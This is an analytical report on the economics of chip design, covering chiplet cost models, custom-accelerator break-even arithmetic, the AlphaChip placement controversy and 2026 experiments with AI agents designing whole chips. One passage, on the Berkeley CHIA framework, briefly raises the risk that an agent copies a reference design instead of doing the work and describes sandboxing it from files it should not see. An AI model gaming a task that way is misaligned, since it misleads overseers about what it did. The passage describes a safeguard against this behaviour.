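Zhang and Shen estimate that, at a volume of a million units, the original single-die GA100 would cost $2,308 per package and their own design $1,792. Across seven processors modelled on commercial products, their designs cost 27 per cent less on average, and half of the saving came from lower one-time costs. These estimates come from a cost model that assumes every block performs equally well on any permitted node and does not calculate power or heat. A 28 nm cache is likely to be slower and use more energy than a 7 nm one, so a real design team might reject the cheapest option.

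Companies could spread the cost further by sharing one stock of chiplets. Jin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mozart* how large that stock would have to be. Their software chooses a set of 14 nm chiplets, then assembles a separate accelerator for each neural network, using different chiplets and memory types for different layers. They tested it on image-recognition networks and a 66-billion-parameter language model.

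Accelerators built from eight chiplet types came within 5 per cent of the energy use possible with unlimited variety, and within 9 per cent on energy multiplied by cost. Compared with one uniform design, they used 43.5 per cent less energy, and their energy multiplied by cost was 25.4 per cent lower. The gains were smaller when the system generated text one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory. When Jin and colleagues served the language model under realistic limits on response time, they saved 15 to 19 per cent of the energy used to process prompts.

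These comparisons count only manufacturing costs. When the researchers added one-time costs for 200 networks, at volumes of one to three million units, those costs made up most of the total, and sharing eight chiplets reduced them substantially. The results come from simulation, and Jin and colleagues left analysis of heat and power delivery to future work. Someone would also have to design the eight chiplets, keep them in production and sell them to companies that may compete with one another.

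### Obsolescence, delay and the supplier's margin

The break-even formula assumes that the custom chip stays useful for as long as the GPU would have. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes long design cycles as a risk when model architectures change quickly. In the illustrative example, if the workload changes before the company can use its chips, it has wasted $7,000 on each one and still has to buy the GPU. A 20 per cent chance of such a change reduces the expected saving per chip from $18,000 to $13,000 and raises the break-even volume to about 23,100. If the chance is above 72 per cent, the project loses money at any volume.

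How much efficiency a custom chip loses when its workload changes depends on the new task. Jin and colleagues simulated running neural networks on accelerators optimised for other networks. A design optimised for an image-recognition network used 2.7 times as much energy and took about 15 times as long to process a batch of language-model prompts as a design made for that job. Generating text used almost the same energy on every design they tried.

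The most extreme specialisation is a chip that can run only one model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed 16 chips at 5 nm that hold the weights of GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, in their wiring. The direct method would have needed more than 200 mask sets, costing about $6 billion. They instead put the weights in a few upper layers of metal, so the 16 chips could share 60 of their 70 masks. This cut the one-time cost to $184 million, plus $44.3 million each time the owner changes the weights.

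Liu and colleagues estimate that over three years the system would deliver 12.65 times as much output per dollar as Nvidia H100 GPUs if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as much if they were updated yearly. They have completed the layout but have not made the chips, and their estimate assumes that the owner wants the same model architecture for three years. New weights need only new wiring, but a larger model or a different architecture would need a new design, which would cost most of the $184 million again.

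Delay reduces the saving even if the workload never changes. In *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) calculate that over a 36-month period, hardware that arrives after nine months must deliver at least 1.3 times the value of hardware that arrives after one, because it works for 27 months instead of 35. Zahid works for Nvidia, which benefits when customers choose hardware they can have now, but the arithmetic is sound. In the illustrative example, suppose the company needs its chips at a steady rate over 36 months. If a respin delays them by six months, the company has to buy GPUs for a sixth of its needs, which raises the total need at which the project breaks even from 16,700 chips to 20,000.

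Merchant GPUs also improve while the company designs its chip, and Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth's model of specialised computing centres on this improvement. If a new $25,000 GPU does twice the work of the old one by the time the custom chip is ready, each custom chip replaces only $12,500 worth of GPU. The saving per chip drops to $5,500, and the break-even volume more than triples, to about 54,500. A design tool that shortened the project could therefore be worth more than the engineering money it saves.

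A company that builds its own chip can avoid paying some of the supplier's profit margin. Jin and colleagues assumed a price of $10,000 for an A100, which they say is lower than any they found from reliable retailers. Zhang and Shen estimate that the package inside it costs $2,308, including a share of the one-time cost. The gap is more than three quarters of the price. Some of it pays for circuit boards, software and customer support, but much of it is likely to be profit. A company could keep part of that money even if its own chip were only as fast and efficient as Nvidia's.

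Savings from avoiding a supplier's margin are less secure than savings from better engineering, because the supplier can lower its price. In the illustrative example, a price cut from $25,000 to $16,000 would halve the saving per chip and double the break-even volume to about 33,300 chips. The company would also still pay its foundry's profit margin and, if it has no chip designers, a design firm's.

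## Experiments on machine learning for chip layout

Experienced engineers spend months on physical design, and much of the work is trying arrangements that software can score, which makes it an obvious candidate for machine learning. Google has used machine learning since 2020 to decide where the parts of a circuit should go, and other researchers have disputed its results almost from the start. The dispute matters to chip costs because cheaper design lowers the number of chips a company must sell to break even.

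### The placement problem

Engineers lay out a large chip as dozens of separate blocks. A typical block holds up to a few hundred macros, which are mostly memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, which are small logic gates. Macros are harder to place because a badly placed one obstructs the space around it, while standard cells are so small that a program can treat them as points and spread them out mathematically.

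A good placement keeps wires short, because long wires slow signals down and use more energy. Engineers measure timing by worst negative slack (how late the latest signal arrives) and total negative slack (the combined lateness of all late signals). They also track congestion, because each region of the chip has room for a limited number of wires.

Nobody knows the exact wire lengths until a program has routed the wires, so placement software estimates them. For each group of connected pins, it takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them:

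estimated length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

The half-perimeter estimate of wire length is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains the pins, so pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) give 3 + 4 = 7. The estimate takes almost no time to compute. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the Nature paper that started the dispute, reports that a commercial tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a placement properly.

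### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini and colleagues treated placement as a game in which a neural network puts down one macro at a time. Google later named the method AlphaChip. A game goes as follows:

1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 cells by 30.
2. The network receives the state of the game: the connections between components, the sizes of the macros, the positions of those already placed, and the macro to place next. The largest macros go first.
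3. The network's action is to choose a grid cell for that macro. A mask rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense.
4. Every move earns a reward of zero until the last macro is down. A simple program then positions the clusters as if springs connected them, and the network receives its reward: −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network so that moves that led to high rewards become more likely, and the game starts again.

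The network needs tens of thousands of games, so the reward has to be quick to compute. The reward is a proxy for the timing and power that engineers care about, and contains no timing calculation. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) states that learning is also inefficient because the network gets no reward before the last move, and proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts instead.

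AlphaChip can also learn from earlier chips. The Google team pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then fine-tuned it for up to six hours on each new block. The team assumed that one GPU counts as ten CPUs, which puts fine-tuning at up to 1,920 CPU-hours per block and pre-training at 19,200. Pre-training therefore makes the most sense for a company that lays out many blocks.

### The 2021 experiment

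Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the method on five TPU blocks that the network had not trained on. They compared it with RePlAce, an academic placement program, and with the layouts Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU. A commercial tool placed the standard cells around the macros and measured the results.

| Block | Worst slack, engineers (ps) | Worst slack, AlphaChip (ps) | Total slack, engineers (ns) | Total slack, AlphaChip (ns) |
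|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 84 | 47.6 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 75 | 59 | 98.1 | 170 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 58 | 52 | 17.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 107 | 68 | 97.2 | 141 |

AlphaChip's layouts had better worst slack than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks, but better total slack on only two. They used less power on three blocks and had shorter wires on three. RePlAce ran in under an hour on one CPU, but the team judged three of its five layouts unusable.

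The paper claimed layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in under six hours, and the table supports "comparable" better than "superior". The test covered only five blocks, and nobody outside Google could repeat it because the blocks are secret. The paper also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Annealing produced 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion. Those are proxy measures, and the paper gave no timing or power for the annealed layouts.

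### The objections and Google's reply

Some of the first objections came from inside Google. In *Stronger Baselines*, which became public in 2022, Sungmin Bae and other researchers compared annealing with AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits. They gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and allowed both methods the same computing power. Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the fullest account of the results, reports that annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time and that AlphaChip's estimated wirelength on the public circuits was about 20 per cent worse.

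Google declined to publish the paper. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) says that an internal committee found that the experiments didn't support the paper's conclusions. It also says that simple scripts produced much better AlphaChip results than the paper reported. Slides by a group at UC San Diego also criticised the paper for weak metrics and unpublished code. Without the code or the TPU blocks, outsiders can't determine who was right.

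In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues in the San Diego group tested AlphaChip on public processor designs, using the code Google had released in 2022 and rebuilding the missing parts. Human designers, simulated annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence all generally did better than AlphaChip. The group also found that Google's code took approximate component positions from a commercial tool before grouping the standard cells, a step the Nature paper had not mentioned. These starting positions shortened the final wires by up to 10 per cent.

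Igor Markov, a placement researcher, combined the two studies in a critique that first appeared in 2023 as *The False Dawn*. He argued that the six-hour claim left out pre-training, that timing varies too much from run to run for results on five blocks to prove anything, and that Google might have tested on blocks similar to those in its training set. He also alleged misconduct. Nature investigated, and in September 2024 it removed a warning note from Google's paper and published an addendum by its authors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum and a checkpoint, a saved copy of the pre-trained network.

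Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had not tested the published method. They said it had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training early, and chosen designs at 45 and 12 nm, whereas Google works at 7 nm and below. They noted that on one open design, an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six hours. They also removed the starting positions on a TPU block and found no loss of quality. They pointed out that Markov had co-written *Stronger Baselines* without saying so and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Goldie and her co-authors also had a stake in the dispute, as did Kahng, who helped write RePlAce.

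Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is a blind study of 20 TPU blocks that it ran in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Google could not name the products because of licence terms. It also taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium. A company is unlikely to put bad layouts into chips worth billions of dollars, but production use does not show that annealing or a newer commercial tool would have done worse.

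### The 2025 retest

Cheng and colleagues repeated their study with Google's objections in mind. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, changed most of the disputed conditions.

| Disputed point | 2023 assessment | Google's objection | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | none | removes the method's main advantage | Google's own checkpoint |
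| Computing power | 8 GPUs, 26 processes playing games | Nature used 16 and 512 | 8 GPUs, 256 processes |
| Training length | 200 iterations | stopped too early | 400, with restarts after failures |
| Node | 45 and 12 nm | Google uses 7 nm and below | 7 nm added |
| Starting positions | wires up to 10% shorter | no effect | no clear effect |

On starting positions, the retest came out on Google's side. On most other points the earlier conclusions held. The group compared the methods on three designs at three nodes, and annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases, with shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had better total slack than annealing in a majority of cases. Cadence's placer had the shortest wires of all in eight. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, at 7 nm were among AlphaChip's worst:

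| Method | Wirelength (m) | Total slack (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 1,449 | 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 780 |
| RePlAce | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence placer | 6.1 | 240 | 5 |
| Human designers | 6.5 | 357 | – |

The human layout scored 31 per cent worse than AlphaChip's on the proxy cost, yet its total slack was a quarter as large. Across 30 layouts of a smaller processor, the rank correlation between proxy cost and total slack was 0.09, where 1 means perfect agreement. A network that gets better at lowering the proxy cost may therefore not get much better at chip design.

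The retest also found large random variation. Nine AlphaChip runs on the same small design, all without pre-training, gave total slack between 60 and 355 nanoseconds. Variation this large could easily explain the mixed total slack results in the Nature table.

The retest has limits. The same group ran it, although other researchers reproduced its annealing results. It used no TPU blocks, and it left out a newer version of AlphaChip that positions the clusters with better software. AlphaChip may also work best on blocks like those it trained on, which would explain why Google's blind study and the San Diego results differ. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*, list poor generalisation among the main obstacles to using AI in physical design. Markov reports that Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance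 of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, found that other machine learning placers did worse than RePlAce and other conventional optimisers on 20 circuits.

The dispute over computing power matters little for the cost of a chip. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, the BlackParrot run would cost about $1,900 with AlphaChip and $31 with annealing, both trivial in a chip budget. The quality of the layout and the time it takes to produce matter more. Engineers can try many more ideas if each layout takes 40 minutes instead of two and a half days.

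### Commercial optimisers and AlphaEvolve

The main commercial AI products instead tune the settings of layout software. The software has many settings, such as how hard to push for speed at the expense of power, and engineers traditionally adjust them by trial and error. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus run the software repeatedly with different settings and use the results to choose the next ones to try.

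Most of the evidence for these products comes from their vendors. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai for 100 tape-outs, and cited productivity gains of more than three times and power savings of up to 25 per cent. Cadence claimed up to ten times the productivity when it launched Cerebrus in 2021. An "up to" figure describes the best case, and its size depends on how well the customer's engineers had already tuned the design. There are few independent checks, partly because licences have restricted published comparisons. The San Diego group tested Cadence's placer but not Cerebrus, so its results don't show what Cerebrus adds.

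AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works one stage earlier, on RTL. It uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps those that score well. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplier. Engineers confirmed that the simplified circuit was still correct, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. The existing synthesis software would have removed the same bits later, so the gain came from finding them sooner. AlphaEvolve made one edit to a circuit that engineers had already designed, which is a much smaller task than writing a whole chip.

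### How much layout automation could save

Software and verification make up about 65 per cent of IBS's $725 million estimate for a 2 nm chip, so perfect layout automation alone could save at most about 35 per cent. The true limit is lower, because that 35 per cent also covers other design work, such as architecture. For a company that already has its software, the 35 per cent limit rises to 63 per cent of the remaining budget.

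In the illustrative example of a chip with a one-time cost of $300 million, cutting that cost by 35 per cent would lower the break-even volume from 16,700 chips to about 10,800. AlphaChip automates only one step of physical design, so it would save far less. According to the Nature paper, it was expected to save thousands of hours of work per TPU generation. At about $500 a day per engineer, the rate Olofsson used, even 10,000 hours would cost about $625,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the IBS estimate.

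Finishing sooner could be worth more. If the company in the example needs 16,700 chips spread evenly over 36 months, each month of delay forces it to buy about 460 GPUs instead, at an extra cost of $8.3 million. Faster layout would avoid that cost only if layout were holding up the rest of the project, and verification often takes longer than layout.

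## Tests of AI agents that design whole chips

Most of a chip's design cost remains after layout is automated, because engineers still have to write the RTL, the tests and the software. In 2026 several teams gave all of these jobs to AI agents, large language models that run design tools, read the output and decide what to do next, often for hours or days without human help. The teams report complete designs within days or weeks, but most of the designs are small, and none from 2026 has yet been manufactured as a working chip.

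### Benchmarks for single circuits

Researchers first tested language models on one circuit at a time. VerilogEval gives a model a short description of a small circuit and the names of its inputs and outputs. The model writes the code in Verilog, the language engineers use for much of their RTL, and a simulator checks whether the circuit behaves like a reference version. Later benchmarks have harder tasks. RealBench uses real open-source IP blocks, CVDP adds debugging and writing tests, and ChipBench includes writing reference models, the programs engineers check a circuit against. VerilogEval covers only single small circuits, so a high score is no longer much use to a chip company judging an agent that can build a whole processor core.

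A pass on any of these benchmarks means only that the tests found no fault. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, a survey by Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), stresses that tests give evidence of correctness only as far as they cover the possible cases. There are often too many cases to test. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years to try them all.

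### Design Conductor's first processor

The company Verkor built Design Conductor, an agent that turns a written description of a chip into a finished layout. The paper *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes the agent's first complete design, a small processor core. The agent started from 219 words of requirements. The core had to run the basic integer instructions of RISC-V, an open instruction set, plus multiplication. It had to use a simple five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line to fetch each instruction, decode it, calculate, access memory and store the result. The targets were a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent also had open-source layout tools and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

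The agent worked for 12 hours without help, in a loop:

1. It writes a design proposal that describes every pipeline stage and what happens when an instruction needs a result that is not ready yet.
2. It reviews the proposal by tracing short programs through the pipeline, cycle by cycle. Its review of the multiplier covered seven scenarios and raised two major concerns.
3. It writes the RTL for each module, along with a test, and moves on only when the module passes.
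4. It runs whole programs on the assembled core and on Spike, and compares the results. If they differ, it searches a recording of the core's internal signals for the cause, edits the RTL and tests again.
5. It lays out the core, reads the tools' report on the slowest signal paths, and rewrites the RTL to shorten them.

One bug from the fourth step shows how the comparison with Spike works. A test program jumped ahead to a later address. By the time the core carried out the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction in line, which it should have discarded. The discard logic was faulty, so the instruction ran and wrote a number to register 5. That was the program's third write, which according to Spike should have gone to register 2. The agent wrote a short script to compare the two lists of writes, found the first difference and traced it back to the jump, which showed what logic to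 repair.

The finished core ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5 per cent below the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its score on CoreMark, a small processor benchmark, with that of an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. The agent took several versions of the pipeline all the way to layout instead of only estimating which would be fastest, and found that a core that lost only one cycle at each branch could still meet its speed.

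Without its caches, the core occupies about 0.0028 square millimetres, so the largest die a lithography machine can print would hold about 300,000 copies. The paper's title calls the core Linux-capable, but the requirements don't mention interrupts, which Linux relies on to share a processor between programs, and the team names only small test programs.

The agent sometimes reasoned about RTL as if its lines ran one after another, as in ordinary software. It once assumed, for example, that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit. The timing reports exposed such mistakes, but correcting them used more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for when they use a model. When the team left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes built a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues concluded that experienced architects would still have to guide such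 systems.

### VerTQ and the cost of testing

The task may also have been easy for the agent because its language models had probably seen open RISC-V cores in training. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, call this objection specious, but their next design largely avoids it. They asked a rebuilt agent to design VerTQ, a circuit for Google's TurboQuant method, and knew of no other hardware for that method. TurboQuant compresses the data a language model stores while it generates text. The model keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them. VerTQ shrinks this data 4.3-fold and makes the comparisons without decompressing it.

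The agent received the TurboQuant papers, an existing software version and a prompt of less than a page. In 80 hours it chose an architecture, wrote the RTL and tests, and laid out the circuit for a large FPGA at 125 MHz. The resulting design, VerTQ, has 5,129 floating-point units, so it could do at most about 640 billion operations a second. It is only part of an accelerator, since it sits between a main processor and its memory.

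The team published each design's cost relative to the first core's. The running times below are these ratios multiplied by the 12 hours the first core took.

| Design | Token cost | Running time | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First processor core | 1× | 12 hours | whole programs compared with Spike |
| Adding unit for a network switch | 0.8× | about 4 hours | about 23,000 simulated packets |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 2.1× | about 9 hours | 918,000 test cases |
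| AES encryption core | 4× | about 48 hours | standard cases and about 100,000 random ones |
| VerTQ | 12× | 80 hours | data captured from a language model |

The adder is far simpler than a processor, but designing it took twice as many tokens because the agent spent most of its effort on testing. Even so, the 918,000 test cases cover only a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. Across all the designs, verification and meeting the clock target used the most tokens.

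VerTQ was harder to check than the processor. Spike gives an exact answer for every processor instruction, so any difference is a bug. VerTQ uses 16-bit numbers in many places to save silicon, so its results differ slightly from those of the reference software even when it works properly. The agent had to trace each difference and decide whether it was harmless rounding or a fault. One fault was in a custom circuit for calculating exponentials, which used a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some negative inputs. The agent replaced the polynomial with a fifth-degree one.

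The team had too few simulation servers to test the complete system realistically. It ran all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens, and suggests that more servers would allow 32,000. The test could have missed a fault that appears only when the memory fills up. The team had also put off connecting a real FPGA, so it simulated the computer that controls VerTQ.

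### Redwood and Frostbite

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has gone further towards real hardware with Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power, which it announced in August 2026. According to the technical paper, *Redwood* (2026), two architects wrote a specification and the company's AI system produced the rest in under two weeks: RTL, tests, formal proofs, firmware and the programs that run neural networks on the chip. A smaller version, Redwood Nano, runs language models with billions of parameters on an AMD FPGA at 250 MHz.

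The company also reports that its tests reached at least 95 per cent coverage in every block. Code coverage is the share of the RTL that ran during testing, and functional coverage is the share of listed situations that occurred. Coverage of 95 per cent can leave a twentieth of the list untested, and neither measure counts situations that nobody thought to list. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, adds that the company can change the specification and have new, tested hardware running within 48 hours. That figure excludes runs of the complete chip, whose length depends on the commercial design software. These runs are among the slowest parts of verification, so a real design cycle would be longer.

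Architect Labs estimates that Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at 1.9 times lower power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. The Jetson figures are measurements, but the company calculated Redwood's by using measurements from the FPGA to model a chip made on Samsung's 8 nm process (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

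Nvidia says a successor to the Jetson, due in the first half of 2027, will use 40 per cent less power than the current Super version at the same performance. If Redwood's 3.4-fold lead is over the Super version, it would shrink to about twofold against the successor. Architect Labs would still have to lay out and manufacture its own chip, and it cannot use the FPGA prototype to check whether the projection will hold.

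The company's second design, Frostbite, is a general-purpose processor with a new instruction set. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a different way of running programs, based on interaction nets. A program becomes a graph, and each step rewrites one pair of connected nodes without changing the rest, so the hardware can work on many pairs at once. In the company's example, placing five queens on a small chessboard takes 3,183 steps, but the longest chain of dependent steps is 262, so about 12 steps can run at once on average. Each value has a single owner, so the chip can keep it in a small memory near the arithmetic units, which uses less energy than moving it to and from a large memory farther away.

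Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor across 25 test programs. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that the conventional processor was an in-order core, which starts instructions in program order, and that all tests took place before manufacture. In-order cores usually do more work per watt than the faster processors that reorder instructions, so this is a fair test of efficiency, but it is not evidence that Frostbite could match the speed of a desktop processor.

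TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes that people chose the 25 test programs and the agents could tune the design on ten of them. On the other 15, the efficiency lead fell to 3.83 times, which implies a lead of about six times on the ten. The company deserves credit for holding programs back, because the gap shows how much of the gain came from tuning. It also shrank three of the programs to a 64th of their usual size. Small problems fit into on-chip memory, which probably favors a design that relies on small local memories. A new instruction set also needs new compilers and a reason for programmers to adopt it.

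### A processor that agents improved on an FPGA

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, October 2026) gives more detail about how people and agents divide the work. The University of Tokyo researchers started from a very simple RISC-V core. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, and approved the results. The agents wrote and tested the RTL. For three of the final improvements, the records contain 11 messages from the person and 29 versions of the design, two of which reached the FPGA board.

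The finished core can start three instructions per cycle and reorders them to avoid waiting. It scored 5.61 CoreMark per megahertz, against 1.36 for the starting point and about 2.2 for Design Conductor's first core. The best published open core in the Tokyo team's comparison scored 5.02 and used less than half as many of the FPGA's logic elements as the Tokyo core, though the two teams tested with different compilers and memory. The Tokyo core runs at 130 MHz on the FPGA, so it is slower overall than Design Conductor's core would be at 1.48 GHz.

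Tests on the FPGA revealed a problem that a short simulation had missed. The agents had improved the core's branch prediction, and the new core used fewer cycles over ten repetitions of CoreMark but almost 10 per cent more over 8,000. A worker agent found that the core slowed down suddenly at repetition 238. The core also had a predictor that made some instructions wait before reading memory. Once an instruction was marked to wait, it never ran early again, so the predictor never received evidence for removing the mark. A full simulation of one design took 3.9 hours, compared with 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including setup.

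### From layout to silicon

| Design | What the agents made | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's first core | five-stage processor | layout with an academic 7 nm kit |
| VerTQ | memory and attention circuit | layout for an FPGA, tested in simulation |
| Redwood Nano | AI accelerator | running on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | general-purpose processor | layout, tested before manufacture |
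| Tokyo core | three-wide processor | running on an FPGA |

AI-designed processors have been sent for manufacture before, but they were modest. Halfacree's *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* describes a processor that Chinese researchers generated in five hours, taped out and tested in a small Linux computer. It performed about as well as Intel's i486, which was about 30 years old at the time. Itoh and Kadomoto also cite ChatCPU, a 2024 project that reported the tape-out of a RISC-V processor.

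A layout made with an academic kit leaves out much of what makes a real tape-out expensive. ASAP7, the kit that Verkor used, imitates a 7 nm process that no foundry runs, so its users avoid a real foundry's rules and checks. Design Conductor's AES core reached 3.2 GHz in this kit assuming typical transistors, but a commercial design must also work on chips that come out of the factory slightly slow. A complete chip also needs connections to memory and other devices, a package, a steady power supply across the die, and circuits for testing each copy.

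FPGAs run a chip's real logic fast enough to expose faults like the one in the Tokyo core. But they use their own wiring and clock speeds, so they can't show how fast a manufactured version would run, how much power it would draw or how many dies would work. Redwood's developers had to model speed and power.

### Would agents make chips cheaper?

The saving depends on how much of the work agents take over. IBS's $725 million estimate for a 2 nm chip includes $154 million for verification, and Krishna and colleagues put a 2 nm mask set at over $30 million. If agents did everything else for free, verification and masks would still cost about $184 million, a quarter of the estimate. But Krishna and colleagues report that engineers often put verification at more than half of the total cost, in which case the chip would still cost over $390 million.

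Agents can save much less on small, regular chips. The labour on Olofsson's 1,024-core chip cost less than 6 per cent of the Moonwalk study's price for a 16 nm mask set. Redwood's two architects worked for under two weeks, but it also repeats one computing engine across a grid, so it is more like Olofsson's chip than a large, irregular one. Agents could save the most on large chips with many different parts, but the evidence for those is the weakest. Krishna and colleagues expect teams to tape out the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. In support, they say the agent fixed faults in the code of a much larger processor, but they publish no measurements of this.

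A cheap but flawed design can cost more than a conventional one. In the earlier example of a company that needs 16,700 chips over 36 months, a six-month respin with new masks would cost about $90 million, including $40 million for the masks and $50 million in extra spending on GPUs. If agents saved $20 million of engineering but raised the chance of such a respin by more than 22 percentage points, the company would be worse off on average.

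Agents may still open chip design to people who could never have attempted it. *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take a scientific program, find the part that uses the most time and turn it into RTL with a commercial tool. In tests on programs for molecular dynamics and quantum chemistry, the agents worked without human intervention. They check each rewritten piece against recorded inputs and outputs, so they catch errors only on the kinds of data in those recordings. They also produce only RTL, which someone would have to verify, lay out and pay to manufacture.

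### Why verification and review still cost so much

AI can already automate part of verification. In *VeriSegue* (2026), a language model and a smaller trained model together generate test programs for processors and AI accelerators. On CVA6, an open RISC-V core that the system had not trained on, it reached every listed functional target in each of five one-hour runs. A competing system did so in two of its five runs. But reaching a target does not prove that the core behaved correctly. Someone still has to list the targets and supply a reference for correct behavior, and a new kind of accelerator may have no equivalent of Spike, the RISC-V reference simulator.

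Agents also create verification problems. Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that testing is hard to enforce when an agent runs the whole process. An unreliable agent might also copy a reference design instead of writing its own, which would invalidate the experiment. Their framework, CHIA, from the University of California, Berkeley, lets ordinary code decide which tests must run and uses containers to keep the agent away from files it should not see.

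With those controls in place, agents improved BOOM, an open processor that reorders instructions. The modified processor then ran the full SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite with more than 25 trillion instructions. An FPGA running at 50 MHz and one instruction per cycle would take about six days to do this. A simulator a thousand times slower would take about 16 years, so tests of this length need hardware. The new parts also met or improved on the speed and area limits in both open and commercial design kits, so this result is closer to industrial practice than Design Conductor's first core.

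Human review takes up the remaining time. Krishna and colleagues call it "the major bottleneck" for Design Conductor 2.0, and the only remedy they offer is for designers to settle the main limits on speed, power and area before the agent starts. Adding more agents would produce more designs for the same few experts to read. The agent can also be slow to answer simple questions. When asked how many floating-point units a design had, it sometimes checked the whole codebase for 20 minutes before giving an answer it already had.

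### Machine-checked proof

Proof could reduce both testing and review. Engineers already use formal tools on critical logic, but few projects have attempted proofs for a whole system because writing them has been so laborious. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) argues that AI changes this because agents can now produce designs and proofs with little human labor. It adds that agents make confident mistakes and no person can read everything they write, but a proof checker can check it all. Hickey used Lean, whose small core program, or kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows. A person then needs to check only that the statement being proved matches what they meant, and that statement is much shorter than the proof.

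Hickey directed five long-running agents for five weeks, using consumer subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude. They produced a verified compiler, a small operating program and the design of a RISC-V processor. No person wrote any RTL or reviewed a proof. Each claim came with a simpler restatement and a Lean proof that the claim implied it, so a reader of the restatement would not believe more than the agents had proved. In the mathematical part of the project, the checks caught over 250 errors, many of them in the wording, scope or sources of claims, and no incorrect proof entered the record.

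The proofs cover only part of the chip. In the version first submitted for manufacture, 288 of 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, came from designs that Lean had checked. The agents wrote the rest as ordinary RTL. In the final layout, checked designs supplied about 13 per cent of the logic cells and agent-written RTL about 62 per cent, and the layout tools added most of the remainder. Lean also could not check every step from design to silicon, because no public tool translates general RTL into a form it can check. For the remaining steps, Hickey used SAT solvers, which search for an input on which two versions of a circuit would differ. If a solver shows that none exists, the versions are equivalent. This is strong evidence that the tools preserved the RTL, but it cannot show that the RTL was right.

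The economic claim is less certain than the proofs. Hickey's project measured how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the figure the same day because a repeat run changed the cost ratio by a factor of 52. One of the three runs had an overhead in the range of 10 to 100 times, which the project had said it avoided. Nobody can tell whether the proofs saved money without a comparable project that skipped them.

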